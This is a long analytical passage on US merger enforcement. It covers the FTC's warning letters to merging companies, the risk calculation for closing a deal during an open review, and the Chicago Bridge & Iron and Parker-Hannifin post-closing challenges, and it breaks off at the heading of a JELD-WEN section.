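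Vedova's post gave him reason for concern, since she wrote that a letter was not a finding of illegality. But "across the board" overstates it, because the FTC sent the letters to companies it was investigating, and the agencies have historically investigated about 13 percent of notified deals, according to Mayer Brown. An agency can also have a reasonable suspicion before it reaches a conclusion.

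The evidence about intent is circumstantial. Khan told the House hearing in July that she was "deeply concerned" that the merger boom would worsen "asymmetries of power", and the September post referred to anticompetitive deals "that should have never been contemplated". The FTC's leaders clearly wanted to discourage some mergers, but these statements do not show that they designed the letters to stop lawful ones.

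The letters could have had that effect anyway. The sample letter identifies no product, market or competitor that concerns the FTC, so a company could not use it to work out what to fix. A company with a harmless deal would get the same text as one with an illegal deal, and whether either company went ahead might depend mostly on how cautious its board was.

Four years later, a Justice Department official made a similar accusation in *DAAG Bill Rinner's Remarks to the GW-Milbank Antitrust Salon* (Rinner, 2025). He compared sending "scarlet" letters to a gangster admiring someone's merger and remarking that it "would be a shame if something bad happened to it", and promised that the department's Antitrust Division would not send them. The law firm Wachtell Lipton, which advises companies on mergers, welcomed the promise in *Wachtell Lipton Offers Antitrust Insights from the Administration's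 First Six Months* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2025).

Rinner agreed with Vedova that the waiting period's expiry does not legally clear a merger. He thought companies with good lawyers already knew this and did not need a letter to remind them. They probably did know this, but their lawyers could not have told them whether the FTC had closed its investigation of their deal.

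## What followed the warning letters, and why companies closed anyway

As far as outsiders can tell, the FTC has never sued to undo a merger after sending a warning letter. Until 2024 they had little evidence, because the FTC did not publish the letters or name the recipients. Most of the evidence comes from a lawsuit that Bloomberg News brought to get the letters and from FTC employees' testimony to a congressional committee.

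### Bloomberg's lawsuit

Bloomberg asked for the letters under the Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public a right to federal records unless an exemption applies. The FTC refused, and Bloomberg sued in October 2022, according to Bloomberg News' *FTC Must Release Some 'Close At Risk' Deal Letters, Judge Rules* (2024). The agency relied mainly on a provision of the HSR Act that makes companies' filings under the act confidential.

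On January 16, 2024, Judge Rudolph Contreras ruled that the FTC could withhold the name of a company that received a letter, unless the company had already made its filing public. According to the Department of Justice's official summary, *Bloomberg LP v. FTC* (2024), the name would reveal that the company had filed notice of a merger, which the FTC knew only from the filing. The FTC had to release the letters' dates and standard wording because these came from the agency itself.

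The FTC had also argued that people could use the dates to deduce which mergers it was investigating. Contreras did not see how, because the agency can send a letter at any time before the waiting period ends, so the date does not reveal when the companies filed. Secrecy would also hide nothing from companies that might want to obstruct an investigation, since they had received the letters.

### About 100 warned deals

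The FTC produced 204 letters, sent between June 2021 and July 2022. The letters amounted to about 2.6 percent of the more than 7,700 filings the FTC received in those months. Bloomberg reported on them in April 2024, in a story The Day also ran as *Pfizer, Thermo Fisher among 200 companies warned by FTC over acquisitions*.

The number of deals is lower than the number of letters, because buyer and seller normally each file and each get a letter. The eight recipients the FTC named belonged to four deals. At two letters per deal, 204 letters would cover 102 deals. The true number may be a little smaller, since a deal with several buyers can involve more than two filings. In April 2022, with three months of the period left, Commissioner Phillips said the agency had sent letters in at least 60 investigations. He was probably describing about 120 letters, rather than the 60 Bloomberg reported,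 because an investigation usually covers one deal.

About 100 deals is a lot for the FTC. In fiscal 2022 it opened in-depth investigations in only 0.8 percent of filings, so it warned roughly three times as many companies as it investigated in depth. It kept sending letters after July 2022, though a person familiar with the process told Bloomberg that by 2024 it sent fewer than at the start.

The four deals that the FTC identified were all large:

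- Pfizer's $6.7 billion purchase of Arena Pharmaceuticals
- Baxter's $10.5 billion purchase of Hill-Rom, a maker of medical devices
- Thermo Fisher's $17.4 billion purchase of PPD, which runs clinical research for other companies
- Clarivate's purchase of ProQuest, a data provider

All four companies closed their deals soon after the letters arrived. Pfizer announced it had completed its purchase two days after the FTC wrote to it in March 2022. It later told Bloomberg that the agency had "allowed the 30 day waiting period to expire following their review", although the FTC had written in its letter that the review was "ongoing". Clarivate said it had not heard from the FTC since. Baxter and Thermo Fisher did not comment.

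When Bloomberg published its story, the FTC had not tried to break up any of the mergers it had warned about, and no such attempt has come to light since. In August 2025, the law firm Steptoe still described later challenges as rare in *Merger Enforcement Under Trump*. The exceptions it named were the government's cases against Meta and Google, which concern acquisitions made long before the letters.

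This evidence has two gaps. Nobody outside the FTC can review the full list, because the agency withheld the names in all but four deals. The letters also don't show how many companies gave up or changed their plans after receiving one. Pfizer and Thermo Fisher can afford to defend a lawsuit, and a smaller company might have been more easily frightened, though there is little sign that many were. According to the law firm Proskauer's *New FTC Leadership Continues to Flex Their Muscles* (2021), most merging companies seemed to be ignoring the letters two months after the announcement.

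### Did the investigations continue?

Phillips doubted that the FTC was still investigating many of the deals it had sent letters about. In a speech in San Francisco in April 2022, printed in a trade journal as Phillips (2022), *Disparate Impact*, he said that in some of the 60 matters "we haven't even begun to conduct an investigation". In others, he said, the agency had finished the real work and lacked a reasonable basis for thinking the merger illegal. The FTC was sending companies in both groups letters that described an open investigation.

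Phillips thought that when the FTC had found no problem with a deal, it was either wasting its employees' time or "misrepresenting to parties what is really happening". He thought a warning letter was acceptable if a merger raised legitimate concerns and the staff had a good reason for not finishing in time.

Testimony from FTC managers supports the second possibility. In February 2024 the Republican staff of the House Judiciary Committee published an interim report based on interviews with FTC career employees. According to Bloomberg's account of the report, the managers testified that the agency's leaders sent the letters and that investigations did not continue afterward.

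In May the committee's chairman, Jim Jordan, and Thomas Massie, who chaired its antitrust subcommittee, wrote to Khan demanding unredacted copies of every letter. They complained that she had given no details in reply to a member's written questions after a July 2023 hearing. In their letter, published by the House Judiciary Committee (2024), they also wrote that none of the warnings had led to "any enforcement actions or known investigations". That claim goes further than Bloomberg's story, which reported only that the FTC had not sought to break up any of the mergers.

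The committee's majority was hostile to Khan and chose which testimony to publish. But the witnesses were career employees describing their own agency, and Phillips had made a similar charge two years earlier, while he was a commissioner. Clarivate's experience is also consistent with their account, although an agency can investigate a company for some time without contacting it.

The FTC, however, argued in the Bloomberg case that releasing the dates could expose mergers it was investigating. Both accounts can be true if the files were formally open but nobody was working on them. In that case, the FTC's standard statement that an investigation "remains open and ongoing" would have been wrong only about "ongoing".

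Douglas Farrar, an FTC spokesman, defended the letters as a way "to provide clarity to the greater business community". That is an odd description, since the agency would not name the recipients. A company that got a letter could not find out whether the FTC would ever look at its file again.

Phillips said that the agency's leaders did not want to be associated with approving mergers, and that as long as investigations never ended, the agency could "never be seen as approving the deals". He offered no direct evidence of this motive. It could explain why the FTC wrote to companies whose deals no longer worried it, but the agency may also have routinely sent the form letter whenever a file was still open on day 30.

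Phillips also thought the letters harmed small companies most. A buyer that fears it may have to give up a business has less reason to invest in that business or combine it with its own, and small companies more often need a merger to stay competitive. This is plausible, but he gave no example of a company that had held back for this reason.

### The Justice Department stops sending letters

In March, Eichelberger (2022) reported in *US DOJ joins FTC in sending letters warning merging companies* that the Justice Department had begun sending similar letters. The department had not acknowledged doing so before, and how many it sent is unclear. Seven months earlier, Wilson had cited the department as the agency that seemed able to finish its reviews on time.

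The Antitrust Division gave up the practice in June 2025 with a promise from Rinner, then one of its deputy heads. He also argued that the division's job is to stop the few mergers that break the law, not to deter mergers in general. Harmless deals, he said, should go ahead "without a lingering regulatory review tax". He left the department the following month. His promise was a statement of policy in a speech, so a later head of the division could drop it without changing any rule.

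In July 2026, the division published its own model timing agreement for in-depth investigations. Companies that sign it promise not to close until at least 60 days after complying with the request, and to give 14 days' notice before closing. Collins advises that companies have little reason to sign, partly because they would give up the right to take the division to court over the merger. But the agreement sets a period of delay, which the FTC's letters did not.

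The FTC does not appear to have made a promise like Rinner's. Steptoe's account has the heading "No More Warning Letters" but cites only the Justice Department. The FTC's August 2021 announcement was still on its website in January 2026.

The FTC may have stopped sending the letters. Under its current chairman, Andrew Ferguson, it has resumed early termination, and the Wachtell memorandum on the CLS Blue Sky Blog reports that both agencies have publicly rejected using HSR review as an "extortion racket". Collins's course notes from August 2026 list three ways an initial investigation can end: the agency closes it, the companies withdraw and refile, or the agency issues a second request. They do not list a warning letter. But the FTC could resume the letters at any time, because it did not need a new rule to start sending them.

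### Contracts that require the buyer to close

Many buyers had little choice but to close by the time a letter arrived. Proskauer notes that merger contracts typically require the buyer to close after the HSR waiting period expires. Expiration is one of the usual closing conditions, and the buyer must close once all the conditions in the contract are met. A warning letter does not extend the waiting period, so, as the law firm Hinckley Allen pointed out, the condition may be met even if the FTC has sent one. A buyer that held back out of caution could then be in breach, and the seller could sue.

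The seller has good reason to insist on closing. It gets its money then, and if the FTC later sues to break up the merger, the buyer owns the business at stake. Marathon was in this position when it sold Speedway.

After the FTC's announcement, the law firm Davis Polk discussed two other contract terms that could give the buyer a way to delay. Some contracts make closing depend on "receipt of requisite government approvals", which is risky wording because expiry of the waiting period has never been an approval. Buyers have also sometimes asked for a condition that no investigations be pending, which Davis Polk expected sellers to resist. Before August 2021, a buyer might not have known whether the FTC's investigation was still open on day 31, but a buyer with a warning letter could cite the FTC's statement that it was.

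Lawyers suggested new contract terms for both buyers and sellers. Proskauer proposed that a cautious buyer could make closing conditional on no warning letter having arrived, or that the parties could agree in advance to give the FTC extra time if one did. It warned that sellers would want something in return. Sellers could instead ask for a clause requiring the buyer to close soon after expiry even if the FTC sent a letter, according to the National Law Review. In *HSR filers* (2021), Thompson Coburn urged companies to state who would bear the risk, because older contracts did not make clear whether a buyer could delay closing or a seller could force it.

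So buyers often decided to close at risk when they signed the contract, months before the letter and without knowing whether the FTC would send one.

### When closing pays

A buyer that is free to choose whether to wait has to weigh the cost of waiting against the risk of losing the business later. Suppose waiting for the FTC would cost the buyer $60 million and a forced sale after closing would cost it $320 million.

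The $60 million could include the cost of extending its financing and the loss of employees and customers while the deal is in doubt, both of which Phillips mentioned in his speech. As for the $320 million, Collins explains that a divestiture can destroy value because the owner has to sell at a steep discount, loses the savings it expected from the merger and pays transaction costs.

Let *p* be the chance that closing now leads to a forced sale. Closing then costs the buyer *p* × $320 million on average, while waiting costs $60 million for certain. Closing is the cheaper choice when

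*p* × $320 million < $60 million, or *p* < 60/320 = 18.75 percent.

The buyer should therefore close if it puts the chance of a forced sale below about 19 percent. Proskauer asked its clients to imagine that the letters had raised the risk of a later challenge to "10% or even 20%". If every challenge ended in a forced sale, a 10 percent risk would cost this buyer $32 million on average, and it should close. At 20 percent, the average cost would be $64 million, and waiting would be slightly better.

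The calculation leaves out the risk that remains after waiting, since the FTC can also challenge a merger after finishing its investigation. If that risk is a 3 percent chance of a forced sale, the threshold rises to about 22 percent. The length of the wait matters more. The FTC gave no date by which it would finish, and Thompson Coburn wondered whether companies would ever learn that it had. If waiting six months costs $60 million, waiting a year costs $120 million and the threshold doubles to 37.5 percent.

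There are other reasons to wait. The National Law Review warned that the FTC might demand more than the business the buyer acquired, particularly if the buyer has sold parts of it or let them deteriorate. A loss of $640 million would lower the threshold to about 9 percent. Legal costs add to the loss even when the company wins, and Proskauer thought they could easily use up the expected savings from a medium-sized merger. A company should not rely on averages if a forced sale would bankrupt it.

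To estimate *p*, a buyer can use the three risks that Collins teaches his students to separate: that an agency seriously examines the deal, that the deal turns out to be illegal, and that the remedy is costly. If the chances were 50 percent, then 30 percent, then 80 percent, the chance of a forced sale would be 12 percent (again an illustration). The FTC's letter was informative only about the first risk, and if the committee's witnesses were right, it made a serious examination seem more likely than it was.

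### Why lawyers advised closing

Before August 2021, lawyers generally accepted that closing after the waiting period carried "no meaningful risk", in the words of Cahill's *FTC Update* (2021). Cahill thought that companies with a warning letter now ran some risk of a later divestiture. Others saw no reason to change their advice, and Kelley Drye's *"Close At Your Own Peril" Letters* (2022) told companies to "do nothing special" and close as they would have in the past.

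He wrote that the FTC "held all the cards and folded". During the waiting period the FTC can delay the merger, so the companies have a strong incentive to cooperate. Afterward it has to issue new compulsory demands to get documents, and persuade a court to break up a merger that it had earlier let through. He thought it made no sense for the FTC to give up its bargaining power and then pursue the same case from a weaker position.

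Proskauer reached a similar view by asking which deals would get a letter. A harmless deal would not need one, and a plainly harmful deal would get a second request instead. The letters would therefore go to deals that worried the FTC, but not enough for it to act. If the FTC was unwilling to investigate such a deal fully while it could still delay the closing, it seemed unlikely to sue later. Proskauer allowed for one exception, a harmful merger that the FTC had set aside until it had fewer filings to review.

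Kelley Drye somewhat overstated the FTC's weakness. Thompson Coburn mentions an FTC resolution from the same summer that allowed compulsory demands in investigations of closed mergers over a ten-year period. In 2021 the FTC could also bring its case before its own administrative judge, with an appeal to the same commissioners who had voted to sue. Proskauer considered this a real danger for the companies. Law360's *FTC's Ferguson* reports that the FTC now challenges mergers only in federal court, so that danger has receded.

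Proskauer also predicted that the FTC would eventually have to sue over a merger it had warned about, or companies would stop believing its warnings. Each year without a lawsuit gave companies that received a letter less reason to put *p* near 19 percent.

### How rare later challenges are

To support its advice, Proskauer wrote that of some 60,000 mergers notified over 40 years, the FTC had challenged only one after letting it close at the end of the waiting period. It put the risk at less than 0.0002 percent, but one in 60,000 is about 0.0017 percent, so Proskauer probably misplaced a decimal point. On the illustrative figures above, the corrected risk would cost the buyer about $5,300 on average, compared with $60 million for waiting.

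Proskauer's count of one is also narrow. By October 2021, the FTC had challenged Chicago Bridge's purchase of businesses from Pitt-Des Moines, Facebook's purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp, and 7-Eleven's purchase of Speedway, all after closing. Proskauer may have counted only Chicago Bridge because the FTC sued Facebook for monopolization and the Speedway case ended in a settlement. But all four purchases are relevant to a company that wants to know how often the FTC challenges mergers after they close.

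The survey cited by White & Case covers both agencies and implies between six and 28 later challenges to notified mergers in three decades. Comparing these figures with all 60,000 mergers still understates the risk for a company with a warning letter, because most of those mergers were never investigated. A better comparison is with the deals that were. Collins gives an average of 235 initial investigations a year from fiscal 2010 to 2025, which would amount to about 7,000 over thirty years.

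| Later challenges | Compared with | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (Proskauer's count) | 60,000 notified mergers | 0.0017% |
| 4 (the FTC cases named above) | 60,000 notified mergers | 0.007% |
| 28 (the survey's maximum) | 60,000 notified mergers | 0.05% |
| 28 (the survey's maximum) | About 7,000 investigated mergers | 0.4% |

The rates are rough because the periods do not match exactly and some of the investigated mergers never closed. But even the highest rate is less than a fortieth of the 19 percent at which the buyer in the example should start to wait, and not every challenge leads to a forced sale.

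The warned deals provide more direct evidence of the risk. If each had carried a 3 percent chance of a lawsuit, the odds of seeing none in about 100 deals would be roughly one in twenty, so the true risk so far was probably no higher than 3 percent. But some of the challenges in the survey came as late as eight years after closing, which would be 2030 for mergers that closed in 2022.

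## Chicago Bridge and Pitt-Des Moines: closed during an investigation and ordered undone

The one later challenge in Proskauer's count was probably the case against Chicago Bridge & Iron (CB&I), an engineering company that builds large steel tanks. In February 2001, CB&I bought the tank-building business of its main competitor, Pitt-Des Moines (PDM), knowing that the FTC was investigating the purchase. The FTC won at every stage, but it took until November 2008 to transfer part of the business to another company.

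### An investigation that began after day 30

According to Judge Dennis's 2008 opinion for the federal appeals court, *Chicago Bridge & Iron Company N.V. v. Federal Trade Commission*, the companies signed a letter of intent on August 29, 2000, and notified the government on September 12. The 30-day waiting period expired in mid-October, and the FTC told CB&I only afterward that it had begun an investigation. CB&I agreed to delay the closing, but it completed the purchase for roughly $84 million on February 7, 2001, about four months after the waiting period expired.

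Wilmer, Cutler & Pickering's client briefing *Chicago Bridge & Iron Co* (2003) reports that FTC staff decided against a second request, closed their first investigation soon afterward, and later recognized that this was a mistake. By then the agency could delay the deal only if CB&I agreed to wait or a court granted an injunction, and it does not appear to have asked for an injunction. The FTC's *Brief of Respondent Federal Trade Commission* (2006) adds that CB&I completed the deal before responding to the agency's pending subpoenas and other compulsory demands for information.

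Neither the court nor the FTC explains why CB&I stopped waiting in February. The closest thing to an explanation is CB&I's (2001) press release from the day the FTC sued, which stated that the agency "had earlier decided not to stop this acquisition" within the statutory period. The company apparently mistook the end of the waiting period for a decision, which it is not under the HSR Act. Its chief executive, Gerald Glenn, complained that expiry was "no longer of any assurance on which business can rely".

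CB&I also had a commercial reason to hurry, because it expected to save money by eliminating duplicate workshops, equipment and sales offices. By October Glenn was calling the savings "substantial and proved". The company said the disputed tanks were a small percentage of the capacity it had bought, so it may have thought it had little to lose.

### Two companies that had built nearly everything

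The case concerned four products. The largest were tanks for liquefied natural gas (LNG), which hold up to 42 million gallons at about −260°F and cost $35 million to $50 million each. Tanks for liquefied petroleum gas (LPG) cost about $5 million, and tanks for liquid nitrogen, oxygen and argon cost $1.5 million or less. The fourth product was the thermal vacuum chamber, which aerospace companies use to test satellites in simulated space conditions.

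| Market | What CB&I and PDM had built | Concentration index after the merger | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| LNG tanks | All nine projects, 1990–2001 | 10,000 | 4,956 |
| LPG tanks | Nine of 11 projects, 1990–2001 | 8,380 | 3,911 |
| Nitrogen, oxygen and argon tanks | 69 of 109 tanks, 1990–2001 | 5,845 | 2,635 |
| Thermal vacuum chambers | All the large ones since 1960 | 10,000 | 4,999 |

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index is the sum of the squares of every company's market share. In LNG tanks, CB&I had 45.3 percent of sales by value and PDM had 54.7 percent, so the index before the merger was 45.3² + 54.7², or about 5,044. The merger gave one company the whole market, which raised the index by 4,956 to 100², or 10,000. Under its guidelines at the time, the government presumed harm if a merger raised the index by more than 100 points to a level above 1,800.

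CB&I objected that nobody can calculate meaningful shares from so few sales. The administrative law judge, who hears cases inside the FTC, agreed and set the index aside. The commissioners restored it, using eleven years of sales to even out the fluctuations. The appeals court accepted this for three of the markets but not for thermal vacuum chambers, where the figures were based on one project and one proposal. It still upheld the finding of harm in that market, because nobody else had built a large chamber in forty years and customers' testimony also supported the finding.

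In its press release CB&I had called the FTC's market definitions "tortured constructs", but it did not contest them before the commissioners. The outcome then depended on whether new competitors could replace PDM, and the commissioners thought they could not. Customers wanted a builder that had already completed such tanks in the United States, and CB&I had most of the supervisors and crews who knew how to build them. LNG builders also had to help customers through a complicated federal approval process. In their own planning documents, the two companies had predicted that together they would "dominate" these markets.

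### Evidence from after the closing

Because the merger had closed, the commissioners could also look at what CB&I did with its new position. Dynegy, an energy company, wanted separate bids for the tanks at its Louisiana terminal to save money, and CB&I refused to bid on those terms. BP wanted competition for three terminals, but CB&I would not do the preliminary work unless BP promised it the whole job, and BP gave in.

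According to the FTC's *Decision and Order Partially Denying Respondents' Petition for Reconsideration* (2005), customers had awarded eleven LNG contracts since the merger. CB&I won eight of them, all without competitive bidding. Glenn had told shareholders that the company could "win the work every time" if it chose to.

CB&I argued that newcomers now kept its prices down. It pointed to the three contracts it had not won, which covered eight tanks and went to foreign builders or their partners. The commissioners replied that newcomers may win work because prices have gone up. Suppose CB&I and PDM would each have built a tank for $40 million, while the cheapest newcomer needs $46 million. After the merger, CB&I can charge almost $46 million. If it asks for $48 million, it loses the job to the newcomer, but the customer still pays about $6 million more than before.

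The appeals court added that evidence from after a merger deserves little weight if the company could have manipulated it, even with no sign that it did. CB&I could have deliberately bid high to let a competitor win a few jobs before the case was over. The precaution is sensible but one-sided, because the contracts CB&I won counted against it while those it lost hardly counted in its favor.

The administrative judge found that the FTC's lawyers had not proved that prices had risen, and the commissioners did not rely on the lawyers' price evidence. Every tank is different and most bids are confidential, so even the buyers found it hard to compare prices. The FTC needed to prove only that harm was likely. Its evidence that customers had lost bargaining power is strong, but the record does not show how much the merger cost them.

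### Seven years from complaint to sale

The FTC sued on October 25, 2001. It reported that day that Joseph Simons, who then ran its Bureau of Competition and later chaired the agency, had warned companies that they might end up "unscrambling the eggs". Most of the dates below come from the FTC's case page, *In the Matter of Chicago Bridge & Iron Company N.V*. The last is from Snow (2008), *FTC accepts CB&I's divestiture plan to address antitrust concerns*.

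| Step | Date | Time since the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| Closing | February 2001 | |
| FTC complaint | October 2001 | 8 months |
| Administrative judge orders a sale | June 2003 | 20 months |
| Commissioners uphold the case and expand the order | December 2004 | 18 months |
| Appeals court upholds the order | January 2008 | 37 months |
| FTC approves the buyer | November 2008 | 10 months |

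The trial itself took nine weeks and produced 8,400 pages of testimony. The commissioners then reviewed the whole record afresh. In February 2005 CB&I asked them to reconsider because newcomers had won LNG contracts, and they did not finish dealing with that request until August. The company's appeal was on hold for half of that year. Once it resumed, CB&I asked the court to send the case back so that the FTC could hear the same new evidence, which the court refused in April 2006. Its ruling came 21 months later. (It replaced its opinion with a revised one in July 2008, and CB&I still lost.)

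CB&I owned PDM's business throughout the case. Delay favors the owner once a merger has closed, whereas in a suit to stop a merger it hurts the companies, because they cannot close and may run out of financing or patience. CB&I also gained new arguments as the case went on, since there were more contracts each year for the two sides to interpret.

Such a long delay makes closing more attractive to a buyer. The buyer in the earlier example would lose $320 million from a forced sale and $60 million from waiting. If the forced sale comes nearly eight years later and the buyer discounts future money at 8 percent a year, the $320 million loss is equivalent to only about $175 million today. Closing then makes financial sense if the chance of a forced sale is below about 34 percent, rather than 19 percent. Legal fees and years of uncertainty would lower that threshold somewhat.

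### Rebuilding a competitor

The administrative judge had ordered CB&I to sell everything it bought from PDM. The commissioners thought this would no longer be enough, because CB&I had absorbed the assets into its own operations, and a tank builder competes less on its equipment than on its experienced people and its record of finished projects. The FTC had faced a similar problem in 2002 with MSC.Software, which had bought two competing engineering programs. Three years after the purchase, the programs were out of date, so the agency made the company license its current product instead.

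The FTC's *Final Order* (2005) required CB&I to reorganize the business into two independent companies, "New PDM" and "New CB&I", within 90 days after the order became final. Each had to be capable of winning about half the work in the four markets. Within 180 days, CB&I had to sell New PDM, with no minimum price, to a buyer the FTC approved. New PDM would get a share of the existing contracts and the employees to carry them out, and its buyer would get a free, permanent license to CB&I's technology. CB&I had to pay bonuses to employees who moved and could not try to rehire them for two years. If CB&I missed the deadline, the FTC could appoint a trustee to sell either New PDM or New CB&I.

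At trial, CB&I's lawyers argued that it was too late to separate the businesses. They said the companies were "fully integrated" at every level, and that a new company making only the four products would "wilt like a rose left out too long". After the commissioners ordered a broad sale, CB&I argued nearly the reverse, saying that its pipeline, refinery and offshore work had never been an integrated part of the American tank business and should be left out of the sale. The FTC's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Respondents' Petition for Reconsideration* (2005) points out the contradiction.

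The lawyers' first argument described a real difficulty, because the two companies had built only nine LNG projects between them in eleven years, too few to keep engineers and welders employed. Glenn testified that CB&I would not cut its engineers or project managers even if it lost a quarter of its work in the four markets, because those markets provided so little work. The commissioners therefore kept the other lines of work in the package. They let the buyer leave out anything it did not need if the official monitoring the sale agreed, and they required CB&I to hand over foreign assets only if the new competitor could not do without them.

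The appeals court upheld the order, reading it as requiring a company that could compete equally with CB&I but need not be half its size. The order could include water tanks because they brought in steady income between the rare large projects. CB&I and the monitor could work out the details, and once the government has proved a violation, courts resolve doubts about the remedy in the government's favor. CB&I gained nothing by combining the businesses so thoroughly. The judge's 2003 order covered only what CB&I had bought, while the 2004 order also covered assets that had never belonged to PDM.

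### The sale to Matrix

The buyer was Matrix Service Company, an American tank builder. According to the FTC, it took over "certain tank business operations" and some of CB&I's contracts. The commissioners approved the sale 4–0 and extended the monitor's term by six months. The announcement gives no price and few details of the package, so it is hard to tell how closely the package resembled the New PDM described in the order.

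Matrix was an unexpected buyer, because it had testified at the trial that it would not expect to beat CB&I for an LNG tank. By February 2005 it had won the LNG tank work at Sabine Pass in partnership with Mitsubishi Heavy Industries, but that May the commissioners still dismissed it as a company that had never built such a tank. The appeals court thought Sabine Pass might be the only LNG job that CB&I had lost on the merits. The sale therefore strengthened a company that was already trying to compete, rather than bringing back an independent PDM.

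It is unclear whether competition returned. The FTC's history of the case ends with the approval, and in its announcement the agency described restoring competition as the purpose of the order but did not claim to have achieved it. The sale came too late for customers who had signed contracts with CB&I since 2001. The commissioners had predicted in 2005 that demand for LNG tanks would eventually level off. A builder that starts late in such a market has fewer projects on which to gain the experience customers ask for, and PDM had built up that experience over decades.

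An injunction in the winter of 2000–2001 would have kept PDM's crews, contracts and reputation together. PDM might still have sold the business to another buyer, but the FTC would not have had to design a competitor out of the merged company.

### The companies' knowledge of the investigation

The merger violated Section 7 because of its likely effect on competition, so CB&I would have lost on the same evidence even if it had not known about the investigation. Dennis mentions the FTC's notice when recounting the facts but never relies on it in finding a violation or approving the remedy.

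Closing during the investigation made it harder for CB&I to complain of unfair treatment. On appeal, the company called challenges to closed mergers "unusual" and, as the FTC read its brief, implied that this one had come unfairly late. The FTC answered that the statute allows a challenge at any time. It could also point out that CB&I had closed knowing of the agency's "significant antitrust concerns". CB&I also said that the breadth of the remedy had surprised it, but the FTC had warned in its 2001 complaint that it might require two separate, competing businesses.

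The notice may have mattered most to the FTC's decision to sue. Wilmer, Cutler & Pickering wrote that the agencies had never before challenged a notified merger after closing unless they accused the companies of breaking the notification rules. The firm expected such cases to remain rare and considered CB&I exceptional because it had not closed "in good faith reliance" on a finished investigation. The companies that received warning letters twenty years later could not have claimed such reliance either, because the FTC had told them in writing that its investigation was still open.

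## Parker-Hannifin, JELD-WEN and Facebook: deals attacked after reviewers had let them pass

Parker-Hannifin, JELD-WEN and Facebook had stronger grounds than Chicago Bridge for saying they had relied on a finished review, because no American agency was investigating them when they closed their deals. All three still had to defend those deals in court. The Justice Department sued Parker-Hannifin seven months after it closed, and a customer sued JELD-WEN after nearly four years. The FTC and most of the states sued Facebook over purchases it had completed six and eight years earlier.

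### Parker-Hannifin: an overlap the Justice Department learned of late

In December 2016 Parker-Hannifin, an Ohio manufacturer of industrial equipment, agreed to pay $4.3 billion for the filter maker CLARCOR. The waiting period expired on January 17, 2017, without a second request, according to Parker Hannifin's *Parker Acknowledges DOJ Filing* (2017). The deal also passed reviews in Germany and Austria, and the companies closed it on February 28. On September 26 the Justice Department sued to undo a small part of the deal.

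That part was the filters that clean aviation fuel. Water or dirt can stall an engine, so American airlines require their suppliers to filter fuel at least three times: when it enters an airport's storage tank, when it leaves, and when it goes into the plane. The filters must pass tests set by the Energy Institute, an international professional body. The department's complaint, printed in the Federal Register (2018), alleged that Parker and CLARCOR were the only American manufacturers whose filters had passed. A German company also made qualified filters, but it had no factory or sales network in the United States.

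A filtration system consists of a pressurized vessel that can last for decades and filter elements that the customer has to replace regularly. Parker's elements fitted CLARCOR's vessels and vice versa, so an airport fuel supplier could ask both companies for a price whenever it needed new elements, but after the merger it could ask only Parker.

This business brought in less than $20 million a year, while the two companies together had revenues of about $13 billion, according to Cravath, Swaine & Moore's *DOJ Challenges Parker-Hannifin's Acquisition of CLARCOR* (2017). It therefore accounted for roughly 0.15 percent of their combined revenue. The law firm advised clients that Section 7 has no exception for small overlaps.

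According to Cravath, the department sued after a customer complained about the overlap once the waiting period was over. Patricia Brink, the department's director of civil enforcement, described the complaint at a conference two days after the filing. The complaints arrived through the department's Citizen Complaint Center, which anyone can contact, according to Wilson Sonsini's *DOJ Reminds Companies That Expiration of HSR Waiting Period Is Not Always*. Investigators then found an email that a Parker vice president had written a few weeks before the companies announced the merger. He pointed out "the notable area of overlap" in aviation fuel filters, asked whether Parker should be "forthcoming" about it, and mentioned that the company was preparing in case it had to sell CLARCOR's filter business.

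The email does not prove that Parker broke any rule during the first review, though it looks bad. The department sued only under Section 7 and did not accuse the company of leaving anything out of its merger filing. Brink advised only that where two companies have a "clear and obvious overlap", "it may behoove counsel to raise it".

The department could also have found the overlap without Parker's help. By the department's own account, the two companies had marketed their filters with cross-references to each other's part numbers, and in a 2013 lawsuit Parker had described how difficult it was to qualify such filters. But a reviewer with a month to read the filing for a $4.3 billion deal would have had to notice a product line worth a few million dollars to each company. Lawyers at Latham & Watkins remarked in *Latham Offers Three Lessons from DOJ Lawsuit to Unwind Merger* (CLS Blue Sky Blog,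 2017) that the department had not explained why it let the deal through in January.

The department did accuse Parker of withholding information after the merger, when it no longer had a waiting period to make the company hurry. In *Justice Department Files Antitrust Lawsuit Against Parker-Hannifin*, it complained that the company had "failed to provide significant document or data productions" during the investigation. Parker replied that it had cooperated fully.

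Parker had also refused to agree to satisfactory terms for running the two filter businesses separately in the meantime, and Brink gave this as the reason for going to court. Parker already planned to shut CLARCOR's filter factory and move production to its own. If it had done so, the department might have had to design a competitor to replace one that no longer existed, as the FTC had to with Chicago Bridge.

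The suit moved quickly. On October 16 the court ordered Parker to preserve the filter assets. Two days later, Parker and CLARCOR argued that the government had waited too long, and by early November Parker had reportedly offered to sell the business, according to headlines in Law360's *United States of America v. Parker-Hannifin Corporation et al*. The two sides filed a settlement on December 18, so the court never ruled on the argument about delay. (The judge was James Boasberg, who would later hear the Facebook cases.)

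The settlement required Parker to sell CLARCOR's whole Facet business, not just the fuel filters in dispute. The business also made filters for ships and for treating water, and it had sites in Oklahoma and five European countries and a testing laboratory in North Carolina. The Justice Department wanted the buyer to have "a viable, ongoing business", which a few product lines might not have been. For 12 months, Parker could not rehire employees who left with the business. It also could not buy back the aviation filters while the judgment lasted, up to ten years.

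Facet had about 260 employees and annual revenues of about $60 million, according to Parker Hannifin's *Parker Completes Divestiture of Facet Filtration Business to Filtration Group Corporation* (2018). Those revenues were at least three times what the department had complained about, though still only about 4 percent of CLARCOR's sales. The buyer, Filtration Group, took over on April 30, 2018, fourteen months after the merger, whereas Chicago Bridge's sale had taken almost eight years. The department believed it had obtained everything it could have won at trial.

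Parker came close to owning Facet again in November 2025, when it agreed to buy Filtration Group itself (Bloomberg, *Parker-Hannifin to Buy Filtration Group for $9.25 Billion*, 2025). The seller, Madison Industries, kept Facet, according to Lincoln International's *Madison Industries Agrees to Sell Filtration Group to Parker Hannifin*. The ban on buying back the aviation filters, which could run until 2028, may be the reason. Donaldson, another American filter company, completed its purchase of Facet in May 2026 (Donaldson, 2026). The divested business has therefore changed owners twice without returning to Parker, though that alone does not show whether airports pay less for filters.

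### JELD-WEN: a customer wins where the department did not sue

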